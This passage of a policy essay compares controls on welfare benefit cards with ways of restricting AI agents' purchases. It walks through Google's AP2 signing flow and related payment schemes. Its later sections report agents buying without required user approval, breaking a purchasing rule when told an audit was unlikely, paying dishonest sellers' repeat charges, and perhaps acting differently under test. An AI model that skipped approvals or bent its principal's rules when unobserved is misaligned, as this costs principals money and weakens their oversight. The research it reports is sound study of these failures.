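The figures cover almost entirely different costs, so they are not strictly comparable. The Australian one includes software, bank accounts, lost cards and department staff, but nothing that shops paid. The American one includes only what shops would pay, and the EBT system already existed. The Australian figure is money the government had already spent, whereas the American one is a forecast from groups with an interest in a high number. The consultants also discounted their costs to 2015/16, and the A$11,440 is not discounted, so 30 cents is probably a little low. But some cardholders received more than A$550 a fortnight, which would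 make 30 cents too high.

The choice of denominator also matters. Sugary drinks account for about 9% of SNAP spending, or $8.6 billion a year, so the forecast comes to about 9 cents per dollar spent on those drinks. Including candy in the denominator would lower that figure.

### When sellers leave

Independent shops left WIC when the program switched to cards, both in Texas and nationwide. They kept leaving for months after the switch, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the Texas study. In Meckel's account, they left because they could no longer overcharge, so shops that had never overcharged had less reason to leave. It is unclear how many families lost access as a result, since participation fell in Texas but the studies covering many states found no significant change or a small rise.

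Stores have so far stayed in SNAP under the soda limits, but some households may have left. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas estimate that the limits cut the number of households on SNAP by an average of 3,351 per state each month, or 0.8% of the December 2025 level. New work requirements were also reducing enrolment during this period, so it is hard to isolate an effect this small. If the effect is real, purchase limits can put people off a benefit even when their local shops still accept the card.

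With health cards, the prospect of losing sellers was enough to make the IRS extend its deadlines for item checks. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how many stores would have dropped the cards under an immediate deadline.

Most Australian shops had never signed up for the Cashless Debit Card, so they had no agreement to withdraw from, but cardholders could move away. The Centre for International Economics cites research by Vincent, Markham and Klein, who found that net migration was 9.3% lower in Ceduna, Wyndham and Kununurra than in similar towns without the card. Interviews in Ceduna and the East Kimberley also suggested that people were moving away. The timing is consistent with the card being the reason, but doesn't prove it.

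### Does diversion move elsewhere?

A till can't detect whether someone will resell the milk later, so tighter checks might lead more people to resell what they buy or find a shopkeeper willing to ring up a false sale. All the programmes have these workarounds, but none has measured them before and after tightening its checks.

Without such measurements, a check that reduced diversion could look as if it had only shifted it to another method. Suppose people in a town divert $100 a month, $80 by buying beer that the till records as groceries and $20 by reselling milk. A new item check cuts the beer purchases to $10. Total diversion falls to $30, but resale's share rises from a fifth to two-thirds. An investigator who saw only the remaining cases might think people had switched to resale, even though resale had not increased.

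SNAP's move from coupons to cards is the closest thing to a test. Cards made it harder to sell benefits on the street, but the share trafficked at small groceries was no lower in 2015–2017 than in the 1990s. Some of the street trade may have moved into those shops, or trafficking in the shops may have continued as before. Data on trafficking by cardholders would help settle this, but the Congressional Research Service found no national rate.

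In WIC, overcharging fell, but the independent shops that stayed in the programme shifted part of the cost to their other customers by raising prices. With FSAs, a letter of medical necessity can permit a purchase that the till would refuse, and the IRS's 2024 warning suggests that some people obtain letters for ordinary food and wellness products. Australian item checks closed the gift-card loophole but could not stop neighbours swapping groceries for beer.

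The soda limits are some evidence that people don't always find a way round restrictions. Paying cash for cola is legal and much easier than reselling milk, yet soda purchases fell. Some recipients may have used their EBT cards in a neighbouring state instead, but Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas couldn't test this because their data don't include shop locations.

### How small is measured diversion?

Only SNAP has a proper estimate of diversion, and that estimate covers only stores that trade benefits for cash. Even at the upper end of GAO's range for 2012–2014, $4.7 billion a year, this kind of diversion would be a small share of benefits, about 6.5%.

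The average trafficking rate is low largely because most people shop at supermarkets. In Wilson's updated estimates for 2015–2017, small groceries and convenience stores took 7% of SNAP money but accounted for about 60% of trafficking. If USDA's assumption about dishonest stores is right, roughly 14 cents of every SNAP dollar spent in those shops was traded for cash. Trafficking was also more common in poor areas, with a rate of 2.3% where more than 30% of households were poor and 0.5% where no more than 10% were. Wilson's older definition gives 5.8% for the poorest areas, so the local figures are much less certain than the national one.

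The 12% figure for HSAs is larger, but some of the sellers it counts as non-medical were grocery stores with pharmacies. Australia's refused payments, a few for every hundred that went through, can't be used to estimate diversion either, because diversion consists of the purchases the card failed to stop.

### Following the rule and achieving the aim

Diversion involves only the restricted money, but a rule usually aims to affect how people live, which also depends on the rest of their money. Suppose an Australian cardholder receives A$550 a fortnight and spends A$60 of it on beer. The card restricts A$440 and leaves A$110 free, so the person can keep buying the same amount of beer without diverting any restricted money.

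The Cashless Debit Card's spending records left out participants' unrestricted money, so they could overstate the share spent on food. The Centre for International Economics found that food accounted for about 30% of card spending, compared with slightly more than 15% of the budgets of welfare households nationally. Someone who spent A$132 of the card's A$440 on food would have spent 30% of the restricted money on it, but only 24% of the full A$550. Higher food prices in remote towns may explain some of the remaining gap. The Centre concluded that it couldn't tell from the data whether people were spending less on alcohol, drugs or gambling. Most participants also told the University of Adelaide that they had not engaged in the behaviours the card targeted before it was introduced, so even perfect compliance would have changed little for them.

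The soda limits have led households to buy less soda on average, even though the rules let them buy as much as before with other money. That is a step towards the limits' aim of better health, but so far the evidence for health benefits comes from a model.

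## How purchases by AI agents are restricted today

AI agents can pay with their users' ordinary bank cards, so their purchases pass through the same shops, card networks and issuers as anyone else's. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay without seeing the card details. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and offered it first to American Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Users add a card once and then approve each purchase, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). They approve it with Face ID, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

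Wallet users can enforce their own rule on goods by turning down anything they don't want, but only if they read what they are approving. A principal who wants an agent to buy something overnight or reorder supplies every week without asking needs a rule that applies automatically.

### Where a rule on goods can go

Suppose a company lets an agent order office supplies but not alcohol. The easiest way to set this rule is to write "don't order alcohol" in the agent's instructions. The language model behind the agent then determines which products the rule covers. If the model misreads the rule or fails to apply it, nothing else stops the order.

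The company can also put the rule in the software that passes the agent's orders to shops. This can be ordinary code, which applies the rule the same way every time, regardless of what the agent says. It works only if the code can identify each product and the agent has no other way to place an order.

A newer method is the signed purchase authorisation, in which the principal sets limits in advance and signs them digitally so that a shop or payment firm can check that nobody has altered them. The best documented version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). *AP2*, the protocol's own introduction to the scheme, argues that payments can't depend on interpreting a language model's output. The designers also treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

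The last two places where a purchase can be restricted are the card issuer and the seller. As with benefit cards, the issuer can refuse certain types of seller but can't see which goods are being bought. The seller knows what is in the basket but normally doesn't know what the agent's principal has forbidden.

### Which schemes are in use

OpenAI's first attempt at purchases inside ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, began in September 2025 and lasted about six months. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026), OpenAI stopped developing Instant Checkout as a standalone feature in March 2026 but still uses the protocol to bring shops' product catalogues and promotions into ChatGPT.

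Few people had used Instant Checkout to buy anything. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*). Walmart customers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside the chatbot than when they clicked through to the shop. A Walmart executive thought shoppers worried about getting five separate boxes instead of one delivery. Under the new arrangement, shoppers who find a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT usually pay in the merchant's own online shop, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming 'inside ChatGPT' through agentic storefronts*.

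In June 2026 Visa announced that it was embedding its payment network in ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). Mastercard has an agent payment programme called Agent Pay and has published Verifiable Intent, a draft standard for signed authorisations. It said that tools for using the standard with Agent Pay would follow.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent are at an earlier stage than ChatGPT Wallet. On 28 April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for logging in and proving identity. PYMNTS reported that a FIDO working group would review and develop both, and FIDO Alliance lists members from Mastercard and Visa as the group's chairs. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 the same day, which covers purchases made while the user is away, such as buying limited tickets the moment they go on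 sale, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Developers can already build with the published specification and code samples, but it is unclear how many real purchases use them.

### One purchase under AP2

*Flow Examples*, from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), sets out in order the steps an agent follows to buy gold trainers in a women's size 9. The user doesn't want to pay more than $200 and won't be present for the purchase.

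1. The agent drafts two sets of limits. The limits for the shop name the acceptable product and the allowed seller. The limits for the payment firms allow up to $200, payable to that seller.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the limits to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The signed limits name the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them, and in the example they expire after an hour.
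3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the trainers at $199.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two final authorisations, one for this basket and one for the $199 payment.
5. The agent sends the payment authorisation to the firm that holds the user's card details. That firm checks it against the user's limits and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card.
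6. The agent sends the token and the basket authorisation to the shop. The shop checks that the trainers are on the user's list, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to this basket, and both the shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

According to Agent Payments Protocol's *Payment Mandate*, the firm in step 5 receives the seller, the amount, the card and a hash, a string of characters computed from the checkout. The hash ties the payment to one basket without revealing its contents, so the firm never sees the word "trainers".

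Suppose the agent picks $180 boots from the same shop instead. The payment side would approve because the price is under the limit and the seller is allowed, so only the shop's check would stop the sale. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the shop to make this check in ordinary code, even if the shop uses its own AI agent. The shop can refuse the sale or return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket in person.

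This purchase goes through two of the four checks used for benefit cards, the approved-seller check and the item-level check. AP2's payment limits don't cover the type of seller, although the card's issuer can still refuse a merchant category code, as it can for any cardholder. The purchase is reviewed afterwards only if somebody disputes it. The signed authorisations and receipts then show what the user allowed and what the shop charged for. The bank holds only the payment part of this record and has to get the list of goods from the shop or the agent. AP2's designers would like an automatic way to fetch the list, but the current version has none.

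The item check depends on the shop, which earns money by selling the boots. A careless shop might skip the check, and a dishonest one could write "trainers" in the signed checkout and send boots, because the signature proves who wrote the list but not what the shop sent.

The parties can also be less separate than they look, because one company may supply the agent, run the approval screen and hold the card details. In one version of the scheme, that company signs the limits with its own key instead of the user's, so the shop has to trust the company's word that the user agreed.

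### What the list of goods can express

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines two kinds of limit on a basket, a list of allowed sellers and a list of acceptable products. The product list works more like a WIC food list than like SNAP's exclusions, because it allows only what the user has named. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives an example in which the agent may buy one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with the blue shoes and the socks passes. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one with only the red shoes, because the basket has to match the whole list. Adding any other item would also make it fail.

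Each acceptable product needs an identifier, which will often be the shop's own stock code. This makes the check easy for the shop, but a user who would accept the same shoe from either of two shops may have to list a different code for each. The rule also covers only a single checkout. A user can authorise repeated payments up to a total budget, but would seem to need a new product list for each weekly grocery order.

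The company's rule against alcohol doesn't fit this format, because the company would have to list every other product in the shop. Developers can add a new kind of limit to AP2 if they define its format and how to check it, but each shop would need software that supports the new limit and a way to identify which of its products are alcoholic.

Vague requests also cause trouble. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The payment side can check the price limit, but "close to the main stage" has no product code, so the agent must list specific seats for the user to approve, or the shop can require the user to come back and confirm.

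A shop that doesn't support AP2 makes none of these checks. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a companion scheme for how agents and shops handle a checkout, bars both sides from switching back to an unprotected checkout once they have agreed to use AP2 for a purchase. But it doesn't stop an agent from going to a shop that never offered AP2, where any limits on an order would depend on the agent's instructions, the software around the agent and the card issuer.

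That is a reason to check on the agent's side as well. Agent Payments Protocol developers suggest having ordinary code inspect the final authorisation before adding the agent's signature, so that an agent that produced the wrong basket couldn't sign for it.

### What each scheme records about the goods

| Scheme | What the payment approval limits | Who has the list of goods | Rule on permitted goods |
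|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | seller, amount, one checkout, expiry | seller | none in the payment token |
| AP2 | seller, amount, card, dates, budget | seller and agent | list of product identifiers |
| Verifiable Intent (draft) | amount and payee | seller and agent | allowed items, with descriptions for information only |

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the buyer approves a specific basket and OpenAI arranges for a single-use token to pay for it. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token carries a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, the seller's identity and a reference to the checkout. The protocol's *Delegate payment* describes these as limits on time and money. The goods appear in the seller's checkout record, which Stripe documents as a list of line items. If the seller swapped one $40 product for another after the buyer approved the basket,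 the token's limits wouldn't reveal the swap.

Verifiable Intent also splits the information, sending the payment details to the card network and the basket to the seller. Its documentation distinguishes between buying "these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", which the user confirms, and buying a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, where the agent chooses. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), software enforces the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys. Users can also sign a list of allowed items, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. This leaves it somewhat unclear how strictly the draft expects the item list to be enforced, and a racket of the wrong brand could apparently go through.

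### How purchasing agents behave

Specifications describe what should happen, so they can't show how often agents buy the wrong thing. A news report and two experiments provide some evidence on that, but all three are from 2025 and concern older models than people use now.

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for delivery, at $31.43 including fees, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before buying. A rule on permitted goods would not have prevented this, because he wanted eggs. The approval step failed, and ChatGPT Wallet now handles that step with a security check for every purchase.

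Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a longer trial called Project Vend. For about a month, a Claude model managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model's worst decision came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube, when it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The purchase was a poor way to carry out the model's task, which was to stock popular products at a profit, but it was not forbidden.

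Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. Every model they tested tended to accept the first offer. This made the advantage businesses got from answering quickly 10 to 30 times as large as the advantage from offering better quality. An agent could do this while perfectly following a list of permitted goods, because the list doesn't identify which seller has the best offer.

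All three show agents spending badly or without approval, but none measured how often an agent keeps to a rule on permitted goods. People have also manipulated agents into making the wrong purchases, so a principal has reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

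## What the benefit-card evidence implies for AI agents

Several writers have compared limits on agents' spending with older ways of controlling money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, suggests that regulators could register the wallets that agents control, cap their spending and restrict what the money can be spent on. The proposal is based on money laundering and sanctions law, which requires banks and card networks to watch for illegal payments and block them. Denton argues that this enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as most payments pass through a few large firms.

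Hoppier, a company that sells restricted cards, starts instead from an employee's allowance, such as $500 for a staff trip at named vendors. It wants the limit on the money rather than in the agent's instructions, so that someone who tricks the agent past an approval step still faces the card's limit. The Atlanta Fed (2025) likens payments that follow preset rules to envelopes of cash labelled for groceries or bills.

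None of these comparisons uses the record of benefit cards, which shows where such limits fail. Sanctions depend on who receives the money, which a bank knows, but limits on what the money is for usually depend on the goods bought, which the bank can't see. Hoppier's example of a card that works only at food merchants has the same weakness, since many of those merchants also sell other goods.

### Deciding what counts as forbidden

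Limiting what AI agents may buy requires almost all the same work of classifying goods. That work should get cheaper, because an online order already lists the items and software can read a product page much faster than a shopkeeper can edit a price file. A language model could probably sort the roughly 650,000 food and drink products on the American market into soda, candy and everything else at a price a small shop could afford.

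But reading the labels didn't settle the hard cases under the soda and candy limits. Anyone can see that a KitKat contains flour, but Idaho and Louisiana disagreed about whether flour should matter, and an agent's order form can't settle that. Some rules also depend on what the buyer wants the item for. If a company forbids its agents to buy entertainment, an order for a "projector" can be complete and accurate without showing whether the projector is for a meeting room or a film night. FSA administrators have the same trouble with gym memberships.

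If a language model decided at the moment of purchase whether a product was allowed, the limit would again depend on the model's reading of the rule, which is the problem signed authorisations are meant to solve. It would probably be better for a model to sort the products in advance, a person to settle the doubtful ones, and ordinary code to apply the finished list. WIC works in roughly this way, except that here a model would do some of the clerical work.

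Agents have trouble with vague rules even when the rules concern only a number. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks. When the user set a maximum, 85% of the results stayed within it. When the user asked to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, often because the agent treated the figure as a maximum and spent too little.

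### Who would gain from a false sale

SNAP trafficking requires a shopkeeper who wants easy money and a cardholder who badly needs cash. According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *How the USDA is Working to Reduce SNAP Fraud*, USDA's study of 2009–2011 found that retailers started most of the trafficking. A seller has the same motive when the customer is an AI agent. For example, an online shop could bill an agent $100 for printer paper and send nothing.

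The buyer's motive is different, because an agent has no personal expenses such as rent. The person most likely to gain is a human who controls the agent, such as an employee who has it place a sham stationery order with a friend's shop and splits the money with the friend. That is ordinary expenses fraud committed through the agent.

An agent can also break a rule without being bribed. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions included an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, which in its strictest wording required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across all the pressures the researchers tried, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. The $2,400 saving would have gone to the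 fictional employer, not the models. An agent might therefore buy a forbidden product if a seller offered it under a permitted name at a good price, though this experiment didn't include such a seller.

Simple deception may be the bigger risk, because it needs only one dishonest party. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave agents small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three of the twelve models handled 79 of the 80 payment tasks correctly, so not every agent has this weakness. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service that supplied the models, and each model attempted each task only once. The agents were allowed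 to buy the data, so the results concern wasted money, not diversion.

Fuller records should make much of this easier to catch. SNAP payment records don't name products, but an agent's principal can keep the seller's quote, the order and the receipt. Of the 141 successful tricks Chen and colleagues recorded, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed ones. A program that compares each bill with earlier receipts and the price list would stop most of them.

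An agent's explanations can also help reviewers find violations. Okamoto and colleagues recorded more than 6,000 violations, and in 96% of them the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule, so a reviewer could find them by searching for it. The rest didn't mention the rule, and two of the most compliant models had the highest share of these silent violations. A model that seldom breaks rules therefore isn't necessarily easy to audit.

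However, the records are usually scattered among the agent's provider, the shop and the payment firm. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes a random reference for each job, which every company involved would store so that they could match their records later. This would expose contradictory records, but it would not catch a shop and a dishonest employee who both falsely confirm that the paper arrived. Somebody has to check that the goods are there, and a purchase like "market research" may leave nothing physical to check.

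### Would small sellers turn restricted agents away?

About a tenth of independent shops left WIC when benefit cards arrived. Meckel attributes this to the shops no longer being able to overcharge, which suggests that sellers who profit from careless agents would be the first to avoid careful ones. A principal would be glad to lose those sellers. Losing a WIC shop could matter a great deal to a mother with no other grocer nearby, but an agent that shops online can usually buy elsewhere.

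The cost of complying with purchase limits might keep honest small sellers away. The retailers' forecast for the soda and candy limits works out to about $8,500 per convenience store, if the forecast covers the whole country. A shop that keeps 20 cents of each dollar in sales would need $42,500 in extra sales to earn that back, and Etsy's experience with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout suggests that agents don't yet bring in that much.

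Most online shops, by contrast, rent their software. If Shopify added a check for restricted agents, its merchants wouldn't each have to build one. The American soda limits also haven't led to a measurable loss of stores so far, although SNAP brings stores far more money than agents do.

My best guess would be that most small sellers will neither refuse restricted agents nor do anything to support them.

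Agents with the strictest limits then couldn't shop there, just as the BasicsCard didn't work at shops that hadn't signed up. Limits that the card issuer enforces avoid this problem because the seller doesn't have to do anything. A government that wanted every shop to check agents' baskets could pay for the equipment, as WIC did.

### Labelled money

Researchers attribute the fall in soda purchases under the state limits mainly to people's habit of treating SNAP as grocery money. Other evidence supports this explanation. Chicago Booth describes a study by Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo of half a million low-income people in South Carolina who received both SNAP and a cash benefit. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20–30% in the week after the cash arrived but didn't change after SNAP arrived.

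There is no good reason to assume that agents have this habit. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), 20 of 100 simulated residents received a windfall of 5,000 Nepalese rupees and spent 3% to 4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%. This is only one simulation, but it is a reason not to predict agents' spending from people's.

The label might still have some effect. Language models learn from human writing, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites research in which the models were easier to nudge than people. Calling a card "groceries" is a kind of nudge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for mental accounting, in which a model says whether it would repeat an investment after losing the first one, and whether it would still invest after an unrelated loss of the same size. Even a clear result on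 that test wouldn't show what an agent does with two real cards.

It is safer to assume that an agent told to stock the fridge with cola will use whichever card works. Limiting one card then does little unless the same limit applies to every other way the agent can pay. This is easier to arrange for an agent than for a household, because the principal can choose not to give the agent any unrestricted money.

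### Repeated attempts

Australian cardholders had one or two blocked payments a month, and the number didn't fall as they got used to the card. An agent could make that many attempts in a second. If each attempt at a forbidden purchase had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going through, perhaps because a shop has the wrong merchant code, a person trying twice a month would take about 42 years on average to succeed. An agent trying once a minute would take about 17 hours.

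An AI agent doesn't crave alcohol, but it may keep trying to make a purchase in order to finish its job. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, told sixteen models that a user had delegated a purchase and that only recommending a product would leave the job unfinished. Models bought products even when they had reported that important product information was missing.

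Repeated attempts are also easier to stop when software makes them. An issuer could freeze an agent's card after three refusals and alert the principal. Doing that to a person on the Cashless Debit Card could have left them unable to buy food, whereas freezing an agent's card usually just delays an order. An agent's refusals would also be more informative, since an agent that is suddenly refused forty times is probably faulty or under someone else's influence.

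### Who answers for an agent

The HSA rule works, to the extent that it does, because the person who spends the money also files the tax return. Nobody can fine an agent in the same way. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that agents can't legally own anything, so they have no money to pay a fine. Denton lists three parties that might be liable: the agent's user, its developer, and the platform that hosts it. The law firm Fenwick, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, still treats the question of who is liable as open.

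Benefit programmes penalise someone who can change what happens. An HSA holder can choose what to buy, and a SNAP store can refuse to fake a sale. An agent's principal has some of this power because they choose the model and set its limits. The gap between Opus and Sonnet in the repeat-charge test suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. This is a strong case for making a company that runs many agents pay the penalty.

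The case is weaker for someone who turns on a shopping feature in an app. Unlike the developer, they can't test twelve models. If the agent buys something the user clearly ruled out, it seems more sensible for the developer to bear the loss, since the user had already done their part. When the fault lies in a shop's product list, the SNAP approach of penalising the shop makes more sense.

Whoever is liable, the evidence suggests leaving the penalty out of the agent's instructions. Okamoto and colleagues found that ten of the twelve models they tested always followed the rule when it said the law "requires" certified suppliers and did not mention a fine.

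Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B when the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five other models stayed at 100%. The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres, where more parents picked up their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

### When an agent's limits fall on a person

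The shame that cardholders described in SNAP, WIC and Australia carries over to AI agents only where the principal feels the limit too, because a declined card doesn't embarrass an agent and no other shoppers see it happen.

How much control people have over an AI agent's spending limit depends mostly on who set it. A person who tells their own agent not to spend more than $50 is like an Australian who volunteered for income management, except that they can change the rule in a minute. An employee whose company restricts the office agent has less control, but can usually ask a manager to change the limit. If a government or a payment firm applied one rule to everybody's agents, it would also restrict people with no history of misuse, as happened in Ceduna.

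Denton proposes a two-tier system that restricts agents' money and leaves people's own finances alone. This is reasonable as long as people can easily buy the same things themselves. But an agent spends its principal's money, and some people may come to rely on agents because they are disabled or because a shop's website has become hard to use without one. Blocking their agents would restrict them in much the same way as blocking their cards.

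Limits can also be a relief. In a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase alone. Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to act as the shopper and say how far an agent could go in various situations, and the most common answer was that it should check first. But approving every purchase soon becomes a burden and returns much of the work to the person who wanted to hand it off.

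### A fleet spending A$1 million a month

Suppose a company's agents spend A$1 million a month, in Australian dollars to avoid converting the cost figure. SNAP's trafficking rate, which the Food and Nutrition Service puts at 1.6%, would mean A$16,000 a month going astray. In 2019/20 the Cashless Debit Card cost A$6.64 per payment, according to the Centre for International Economics. The cost of applying that figure to the fleet depends on the size of each purchase:

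| | Purchases of A$20 | Purchases of A$500 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases a month | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost at A$6.64 each | A$332,000 | A$13,280 |
| Diversion at 1.6% | A$16,000 | A$16,000 |

For small purchases, the restriction would cost about 20 times as much as the money it protected. It would break even at an average purchase of A$415, but only if it stopped every diverted dollar.

Neither figure is a forecast. The 1.6% covers only false sales by stores, and a different assumption about the stores that USDA cleared would raise it to 6.6%, or A$66,000 a month for the fleet. More importantly, the rate averages over millions of people who act separately, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, as Sonnet did nine times out of nine. So a fleet could go for a year with almost no diversion and then lose a large share of one week's spending.

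The A$6.64 reflects the cost of running a whole welfare programme for a small number of people. A company that adds a rule to software it already runs would avoid most of that. Its main expense might be paying someone to maintain the product list, which depends on the number of products rather than the number of purchases. If that work took A$4,000 of staff time a month, it would add 0.4% to monthly spending of A$1 million, or 8 cents to a A$20 purchase and A$2 to a A$500 one.

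### Rules where a mistake is cheap

For a rule such as "office supplies, no alcohol", the evidence favours limits that the card issuer can apply without help from shops. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes single-use cards, spending controls and transaction monitoring for agents, so a company can already buy much of this. The company could also set a monthly cap, freeze the card after several refusals and review a sample of receipts. The IRS wouldn't accept a sample for FSA cards, but a company can accept an occasional alcohol purchase if checking every basket would cost more than it saved.

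The agent's instructions should still state the rule firmly, because a model that follows it won't attempt purchases that would be refused. But the instructions shouldn't be the only place the rule exists.

An agent could also learn when to ask before buying. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple program on 30 to 40 of a person's own decisions and had it predict which purchases that person would let an agent make automatically. It scored a median of 0.79 out of 1, higher than any combination of language model and instructions they tried. That may be good enough for minor purchases such as socks, but what the program learned about clothes didn't work for hotels.

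### Rules where a single failure matters

Other rules concern purchases that could do serious harm, such as a laboratory's agent ordering hazardous chemicals. The damage such a purchase could do depends little on its price, so the cost comparison in the fleet example doesn't apply.

The evidence favours a list of permitted products and sellers, as in WIC, because a list of exclusions allows anything its writers forgot to include. Approving the sellers isn't enough, since a shop approved for the BasicsCard still sold cigarettes to someone paying with it. Ordinary code should check each order, preferably run by someone who doesn't profit from the sale, and a named person should approve the order and confirm what arrived.

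The agent should also have no other way to pay. Chen and colleagues' agents paid sellers directly in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, so no card issuer could refuse payments to certain types of seller. Denton accepts that token wallets could bypass banks but expects the exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money to remain a point of control. That control would help if the agent needed to cash out, but much less if it bought from a seller willing to keep the tokens.

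A strict list has drawbacks. Californian families in one survey used only about half of their WIC food, and a laboratory with a similar list would have some legitimate orders blocked or delayed. That seems acceptable for chemicals but not for printer paper.

With either kind of rule, a principal can measure diversion better than USDA has. A random check of SNAP stores would cost millions of dollars, but a company can send its agents test orders in a simulated shop for little more than the cost of running the model. Some of those orders should involve dishonest sellers. Agents may behave differently if they recognise a test, so the company would still need to check some real deliveries.
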